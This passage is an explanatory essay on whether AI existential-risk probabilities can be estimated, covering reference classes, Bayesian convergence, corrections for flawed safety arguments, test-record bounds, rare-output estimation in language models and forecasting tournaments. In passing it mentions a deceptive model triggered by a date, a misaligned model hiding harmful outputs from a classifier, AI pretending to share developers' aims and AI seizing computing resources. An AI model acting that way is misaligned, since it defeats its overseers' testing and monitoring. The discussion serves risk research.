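In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach. They argue that there is no reference class for existential risk from AI because it is "an event like no other", but add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct class. Coin tosses are at one end of their spectrum, where past experience is an excellent guide. Car accidents come next. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the choice of past data, which is good enough for selling insurance. Geopolitical events are further along, and extinction by AI is far beyond them.

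Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is more optimistic about events that look unique. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a Greek exit seemed unprecedented. Tetlock points out that it could also count as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. A forecaster can look up how often each kind of event happens, start from those frequencies and adjust. The spread between the figures shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class. Tetlock thinks this method works even for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

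Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these events are still far less unusual than extinction by AI. They argue that the classes people have proposed for it, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, give no information about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can reliably extrapolate from their sizes and frequencies to large ones that nobody has seen, because the same physics governs both. Data from nuclear weapons tests then help to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

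Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is right about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, but it is less convincing about loss of control, and Freitas-Groff's figures mostly concern what would happen after such AI was built. The fate of large animals after humans arrived is weak evidence about what happens to a species that meets a more capable one. It is weak because people design AI and can test it first, whereas the animals did not design humans and could not test them. If uniqueness is a matter of degree, the lack of a perfect class is a reason to give a wide range. Whether a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is useful depends on the decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too wide for public policy. Freitas-Groff concludes from the range that concern about AGI does not have to rest on a minuscule probability multiplied by enormous stakes, but that most classes don't support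 a probability of extinction above one half.

### Why degrees of belief do not avoid the problem

Devanesan argues in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) that forecasters still face the choice of class when they offer a degree of belief instead of a frequency. If we read John Smith's probability as a degree of belief, we still need to know which facts should constrain that belief, including which classes he belongs to. Only subjectivists who permit any consistent set of beliefs avoid the question. Hájek calls their position a "no-theory theory" because it doesn't adequately explain how probabilities should guide anyone.

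Bayesians have a standard reply. People may begin with different beliefs, but evidence will bring them together. Bayes' theorem says that

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another, before taking the evidence into account. The posterior odds are the same ratio after taking it into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

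Take a pessimist and an optimist who consider the same two hypotheses about AI. On the dangerous one, there is a 50% chance of catastrophe this century, and on the safe one, 1%. The pessimist gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 95% and the optimist gives it 5%, so their overall probabilities of catastrophe are

- pessimist: 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 48%
- optimist: 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 3.5%.

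Then they learn something that is twice as probable under the dangerous hypothesis as under the other. The pessimist moves to about 49% and the optimist to about 6%. After ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, they would be at about 50% and 49%, and their priors would hardly matter. But if everything they learn is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and they stay at 48% and 3.5%.

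### Frameworks that predict the same record

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post, calls a probability canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid impact is canonical, because routine observations of orbits push everyone towards the same narrow estimate. The post argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because views that imply very different risks all predict the history of AI so far equally well. It calls this "evidential screening".

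The author's example is a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk. Bostrom, a philosopher, has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Yudkowsky mocked this with a parable about an asteroid that promises immortality. The author treats the two views like programming languages. A future that one language describes in a few lines may take many pages in the other, and in algorithmic information theory each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior probability. A story in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims might be short in Yudkowsky's language and long in Bostrom's. The author says these are stylised versions of their views, and notes that Bostrom considers risks from 1% to 99% without claiming to know the right figure.

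The author argues that the two averages can be far apart even when the hypotheses are moderate, because a change of language can make a whole group of high-risk hypotheses simple and a whole group of low-risk ones complicated, or the reverse. If the evidence barely discriminates between the groups, the two overall probabilities can then differ by almost as much as the groups do, as they did for the pessimist and the optimist. The author proves this step with a short calculation using Bayes' theorem. The calculation also limits the disagreement, since the prior odds cannot differ by more than the length of the translation between the two languages allows. This limit may not help much, because a translation of only 20 bits allows the odds to differ by a factor of about a million, and nobody has measured the length for Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

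The author assumes evidential screening, claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged, but this is false for many hypotheses. If the dangerous hypothesis implied a 50% risk in every century, it would give ten quiet centuries a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 90% for a hypothesis that implied a 1% risk per century. The pessimist's 95% credence in the dangerous hypothesis would then fall to about 2%. Screening does hold if the danger begins only with a capability that no system has yet reached, because both hypotheses then predict quiet years until that point. This reasonably describes some fears about superhuman AI, but not the fear that today's systems are already dangerous.

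The author also argues that new evidence can move people's estimates further apart. Suppose a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. One person concludes that capabilities are growing faster than control over them and raises their estimate of catastrophic risk. Another expects the shock to bring about regulation and lowers theirs. This can happen even if both agree on how probable the news was under each detailed hypothesis. Bayes' theorem then requires them to shift their odds between any two of these hypotheses by the same factor, but their estimates of catastrophic risk can still move in opposite directions if they started with different weights on the details, such as how governments respond to a scare.

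To estimate how long agreement would take, the author models the gap between the two views as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows the gap by one step. If 40% of observations widen it, a ten-step gap takes an average of 50 observations to close. If 49% do, it takes an average of 500, and if more than half do, the views may never meet. Nobody knows this share for AI, so the model shows only that lasting disagreement is possible, not that it is likely.

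### A range instead of a point

Evidence that can't settle a number may still limit it to a range. The econometrician Charles Manski calls such a quantity partially identified. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they have ever stolen from a shop, 200 refuse to answer, and 400 of the rest say yes. If those who answered told the truth, the share of the 1,000 who have stolen is at least 40% (if none of the refusers has) and at most 60% (if all of them have). Asking a million people would not narrow this range if a fifth of them still refused. To give a single figure, the pollster has to assume something about the people who didn't answer.

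According to the post, the record of AI leaves a similar range for the probability of catastrophe, and priors only select a point within it. In the earlier example, the range is from 1% to 50%. Reporting this range seems a more honest way to describe the disagreement than averaging 48% and 3.5%. But the ends of the range also depend on an assumption about which hypotheses to admit. If we add a hypothesis that fits the record equally well and implies a 90% risk, the range grows to 1–90%. The ends of the pollster's range are firmer, because no more than 200 of the refusers can be thieves.

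### "Permanent loss" and finite records

The post's second argument concerns the definition of the event. A common definition of existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The loss is permanent if there is some time after which humanity never recovers, and no finite record can confirm that. Greaves used the example of a seemingly permanent dictatorship to illustrate this difficulty for the people living under it. The post shows that the same difficulty affects anyone who estimates the risk by simulating many futures and counting the bad ones.

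Suppose a program reads the first million years of a simulated future and reports a permanent loss. It will wrongly report the same loss for a future that has the same first million years but in which civilisation recovers the following year and flourishes for ever. If the program instead reports no loss, it will be wrong about a future in which the same million years are followed by permanent ruin. Therefore any program that stops after a finite time must get some futures wrong. The author also argues that halving the error requires at least one more bit of definition, which neither computation nor data can supply, so a more exact definition depends more on the framework of whoever writes it.

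The first part of this proof is sound if any beginning can lead to any ending, as the author assumes. That is plausible for a dictatorship but not for extinction, because extinction is permanent. The argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that "all humans die by 2100" is a well-defined event. The further claim about bits of definition requires stronger technical assumptions about the catastrophe. The author only conjectures that the best short definitions in two different languages would disagree about some futures.

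A permanent loss can also have a probability even if no finite record could confirm it. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, no finite record could confirm that every toss from some point on will be heads, but mathematicians can prove that the probability of this is zero. Finite records only prevent us from counting simulated futures without error. The author's conclusion that a precise percentage measures only the "algorithmic cost" of one's worldview is therefore too strong.

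### Whether ordinary evidence can decide

One reader objected in the comments that we don't need past catastrophes to estimate the risk of a new one. If the inhabitants of a planet that had never suffered an impact saw an object the size of the Moon heading for them, they could use physics to predict the collision. The reader argued that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics similarly bear on the risk from AI. People who argue about that risk do appeal to such facts, and a perfectly patient reasoner could resolve their dispute with the information we already have.

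The author replied that the planet's inhabitants agree on the mechanism, having seen it in other moving bodies, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. Even a large amount of data helps only if competing theories give it different probabilities. If a theory of doom through deceptive AI and a theory of safety through good institutions both predict everything we have seen equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and unlimited computing power would only let a reasoner calculate their prior more exactly.

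The reply works only if both theories fit the record. The author grants that they predict some parts of it with different accuracy, but expects their supporters to amend them until both fit. By the post's own method, however, amending a theory makes it longer and therefore less probable. Suppose that one theory had given a 60% chance that models would attack forbidden targets in safety tests by 2026, and the other 20%. AISI's results would then favour the first by three to one, and adding a clause to the second afterwards would not recover that factor. The objection is right that ordinary evidence can discriminate between views of AI, at least when those views made different predictions. But a factor of three is far too small to reconcile people whose prior odds differ by a factor of a thousand, and models' behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about how governments would respond to a crisis.

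As a remedy, the author suggests that the two sides agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, and on how each would change its estimate if that event happened. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. If the two sides expect such events at different rates but agree that one would raise the risk, their estimates will gradually converge as years pass with or without one.

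### Probabilities as predictions of a method

Höltgen, in a paper from September 2026, denies that the reference class problem "is actually a problem". On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Even the odds at a casino depend on a method. Most people assume that a roulette wheel is fair and ignore its motion, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that measured the motion and predicted better.

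If probabilities are made in this way, John Smith has no true probability of reaching 61 for us to discover. Höltgen also thinks that Hájek's conditional probabilities don't go far enough, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same description of Smith. What we can ask is whether a method is calibrated on the cases we care about, which for Höltgen means that the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that occur:

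p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d,

where each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An insurer that covers a thousand typical fifty-year-old Englishmen can use the national rate and expect 800 of them to reach 61. A hospital with a thousand fifty-year-old tuberculosis patients should expect 400. Both can be right about their totals, although they give Smith different probabilities. Höltgen shows that if predictions are calibrated for each group of outcomes that matter equally to someone, that person can also work out in advance how well a policy will turn out overall.

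This is a convincing answer to the metaphysical question. It leaves more of the epistemic question open than Höltgen suggests, because we still have to judge which future cases a method will be calibrated on. If people with tuberculosis were more likely to buy the insurance, the national rate would no longer be accurate for the insurer's customers, and the insurer would have to notice this before setting its prices.

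Höltgen's criterion gives little guidance on extinction. He accepts that someone who makes only a few decisions with very high stakes can't hope for calibration on so small a set. A single prediction can be calibrated only if it is close to 0 or 1, since the event either happens or doesn't. He thinks a method's good record elsewhere still gives some reason to trust it, but that more caution may be sensible in such cases than with small, repeated risks. He defines Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty that nobody can quantify, as the absence of a trusted prediction method. By that definition, many people face Knightian uncertainty about extinction by AI. They can choose among Freitas-Groff's classes or make up their own, but there are no past human extinctions, so they can't check whether any of these methods is calibrated.

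## How argument errors and scarce data limit a small probability

An estimator who has chosen a reference class and a method can still misapply them. That possibility hardly matters for a forecast of rain, but when a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, a mistake in the calculation is usually much more likely than the disaster. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) work out what a reader of such a calculation should believe.

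Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for its low probability is sound. A safety report that gives a figure of one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The reader wants P(X). Since the argument either is sound or isn't,

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X | A) P(A), and the other term splits up in the same way. So

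P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it does fail. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so a report that calculated 10⁻¹⁵ instead would leave the reader at one in a million too. If the catastrophe did happen, the chance that the argument had been wrong would be 99.9%.

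The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, a calculated risk of 10% stays between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the risk is in that case. Ord and colleagues argue that if an argument for a risk of 10⁻⁹ is flawed, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because practically every other possible value is above 10⁻⁹. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument should lower an estimate that is very close to 100%.

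They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the 10⁻⁹ at face value, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. In a statistical model, the estimated rate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because journals don't retract every flawed paper, though they grant that the hard sciences may be less prone to error.

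They then divide the ways of failing into theory, model and calculation:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's theory failed him when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since nobody then knew that radioactive decay keeps heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

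Ord and colleagues use hospital data to estimate how often people make calculation errors. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. People who estimate catastrophic risks probably make fewer errors, but the researchers doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

These figures show that errors are common, but not that many are large enough to hide a catastrophe. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws, mostly from rounding and transcription, and a rounding error seldom changes a risk by a factor of a thousand. Someone who counts every error as a failure of the argument will get a high P(not A), but should then give a much lower P(X | not A), because most errors are harmless.

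### The collider case

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars we can see. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

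The safety case did have a flaw, but nobody noticed it until 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, everyone able to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year, a limit lower than the original one.

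The weakest part of the formula is P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is wrong. With P(not A) at 1 in 1,000 and a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹, P(X) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ if P(X | not A) is one in a million, and about 10⁻⁴ if it is one in ten. The failed argument doesn't help readers choose between these values, so they must rely on what they believed before reading it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so a forecaster who allows for such errors has to guess.

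Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give P(X | not A). For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, they therefore ask how small it would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, a limit they chose only for illustration, then

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

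Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. But they gave no argument for a higher value, and a physicist who thought the disaster scenarios far-fetched from the start could reasonably put it far below 0.15%. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust an unadjusted estimate of 10⁻⁹, but it doesn't help much in finding the right number.

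### Independent arguments

A second argument can reduce the risk that remains if the first one fails. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and either one, if sound, limits the risk to 10⁻⁹. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻⁶. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when both fail, the same as when a single argument fails, the total risk is about 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁹, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. With one argument alone, it is about 10⁻⁶.

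If the arguments share an assumption, the gain is smaller. When the second fails in 10% of the cases where the first does, both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, and the total risk is about 10⁻⁷. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails),

so the most useful second argument is one that would still hold if the first were wrong.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC combines several arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails. The first is that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If they didn't, cosmic rays would have been making lasting black holes too. If black holes could also quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely, the collider's could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless. Even then, either they would take longer than the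 Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or such black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still observe. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but Ord and colleagues consider the combined argument much stronger than any one of its parts.

Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable in a similar way, by having separate teams write versions of the same program so that a mistake in one doesn't make the whole system fail. This works well if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for it aren't strong enough to treat it as an axiom. Showing that two versions fail together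 less than once in a billion uses would take about as many tests as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

### What a clean test record shows

The number of tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. It gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, we can ask when such a record would have only a 5% chance:

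(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. This is about 1% after 300 trials and about 3 in a million after a million. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹, testers need about 3 billion trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion. The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe enough, which would also depend on a prior.

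Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began their work because some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Three billion hours of testing would take about 342,000 years on one copy, and more than three centuries on a thousand copies running side by side. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, therefore call the statistical approach infeasible for such programs. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that programmers find and fix during testing, can't remove the need for excessive testing.

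Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the required reliability is often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that software in the most critical roles usually has not been rigorously shown to meet the requirement. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". For example, if we start by regarding every failure rate as equally likely, a million trials without a failure give only about a 50% chance of no failures in the next million.

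An aircraft computer may still be that reliable, but its makers have to justify the figure by arguing from its design, and that argument can fail in the ways described above.

People send language models billions of queries a day, which could ease the shortage of data. If someone checked 3 billion answers and found none harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would be 10⁻⁹ per query. At a trillion queries a year, that bound still permits a thousand harmful answers a year. It also applies to future use only if the trials represent that use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

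The rule also works only if someone is left to record the failures. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, so treating each year as a trial would put the risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000 a year. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, warn that historical frequencies understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the collider argument.

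### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate small failure rates in language models without billions of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton, defines the problem as estimating how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when such outputs are too rare to appear in random sampling. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the case that matters most for safety, in which a "catastrophe detector" reports whether an action would cause large-scale harm. The experiments used a much simpler property, whether the model's next token (a word or word fragment) is a specific one.

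One approach is to make the failures more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that testing one answer per request can be misleading, using 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them, but with 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

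They then altered each model's internal activations to make it more willing to comply, and sampled from the altered version. To recover the original model's risk, they weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original was to produce it:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of samples, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to the answer xᵢ. If the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000 samples, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or one in a million. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 harmless samples from the original model would only have shown that the rate was probably below 0.6%.

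The paper checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless samples cannot rule out a harmful-answer rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the much lower estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², have no direct confirmation. Another language model classified answers as harmful or harmless, and could make mistakes. A sufficiently capable misaligned model might also hide harmful behaviour from the classifier.

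Even a correct estimate may apply to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues used a model to rewrite each request in 25 ways, none meant to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording. With the worst rewrite it was 19%, about 200,000 times higher.

Another approach breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If reaching each of nine successive stages has a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, the probability of reaching the last is 10⁻⁹, and each stage is common enough to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to the internal activations of models with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The method samples from an approximation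 of the model's usual activations, and is biased to the extent that the approximation is wrong. Some older methods search for inputs that trigger the output and often find none, so they return an estimate of exactly zero, which reflects a failed search and doesn't show that the model is safe.

A developer can also extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears. Write Q(n) for the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

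−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−d),

where the constants C and d come from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in queries, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. So the riskiest query in 100,000 should have about a 1.7% chance.

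When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested the method at up to a thousand times the size of the test set, and assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

A rare kind of query can break that pattern. If one prompt in a hundred million draws a dangerous response, a test set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. This is strong evidence against relying on extrapolation alone, because a forecast that is too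 low gives false reassurance.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst responses fall close to the forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the median reduction was a factor of 3.3. The training can presumably help only with kinds of input that appear in the training data, so it wouldn't protect against Hilton's model unless someone had thought of testing the date.

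### Track records and exaggerated risks

When nobody can calculate or measure a risk, a government might trust forecasters who have been right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can use a track record to identify forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. Forecasting tournaments grade people with scoring rules. If a forecaster assigns probability q to an event, the logarithmic score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, and lower is better. Both rules are proper, which means forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

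In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster must make about 10⁸ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or 10¹² under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of the better average score. But they show only that these numbers grow as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, respectively, as G's minimum, ε, shrinks.

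The recalculation below is not theirs, and it treats average scores as normally distributed. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below ε. In those cases F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)].

Averaged over all questions, this is about ε²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for ε = 0.01. The variance of a single score is about 1/4, so the variance of the difference between two averages over N separate questions is 2 × (1/4) / N. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the expected advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

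N = 1.645² × 2 × (1/4) / (2.5 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁹.

Under the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is 7/180, so N is about 1.9 × 10¹².

N is smaller if F and G answer the same questions, because they give identical forecasts on 99% of them and most of the luck in their scores cancels out. Under the logarithmic score, the variance of the difference on one question falls from 1/2 to about ε²/4, and N falls to 1.645² / (2.5 × 10⁻⁵), or about 110,000.

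| Forecasts needed from each forecaster | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor | about 10⁸ | about 10¹² |
| Different questions, recalculated | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| Same questions, recalculated | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 8 × 10⁴ |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, recalculated | roughly 1,000 | roughly 1,000 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about ordinary tournaments, since someone who answered ten questions a day would need 30 years to reach 110,000. But their claim that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong. If organisers asked only about unlikely events, about a thousand shared questions would be enough to separate F from G. The rule of three gives a similar number for events that almost never happen. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events,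 there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, so if none did, that would count heavily against the forecaster. For forecasts of 1 in 10,000, the same test needs 30,000 events.

Such a test would show who exaggerates the chance of events like bank failures or freak weather. It would tell us about forecasts of extinction only if forecasters had the same tendency there. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they would, and give the example of an excellent election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year. This objection is harder to answer than the one about sample size, because asking more questions about banks would not resolve it.

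They also think that scoring rules push estimates of rare risks upwards. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so they consider it rational for an unsure forecaster to choose the high end of the range. They acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly speaking, a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a hundred should report about 0.5%. That is far above the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths.

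When the true probability is known, a scoring rule can penalise errors in the tail directly. One such rule, the Itakura–Saito loss, gives an estimate p of a true probability q the penalty

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, one ten times too low gets 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu designed a more general rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their method mostly did best when the rule penalized both errors about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it when underestimates were penalized much more. They could compare the methods because they had reference values for the true probabilities in their small models, but nobody has such values for human extinction.

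## How wording changes the risk people report and hear

A scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe, but this requires them to have one in mind. For very unlikely events, many people seem to settle on a number only when asked, and changing how the question is worded can move that number by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

### A tournament and a change of format

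From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). They estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. "Catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" included a fall in population to below 5,000. For comparison, FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, and later questioned them again in a different format. The table gives the median answers, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* contains the main ones for the superforecasters and experts.

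| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public, first survey | Public, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | | |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

Months of debate changed few minds. The AI experts lowered their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

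The public's first answers looked much like those of the tournament's participants. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that his first thought was that FRI could have just asked random people on the internet. His team then surveyed the same people again, this time giving them examples of events with known probabilities and asking them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". A coin lands tails 1 time in 2, for example, lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 over a lifetime, and 1 random newborn in 10 million becomes US president. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, which reduces expected deaths from 400 million to about 530.

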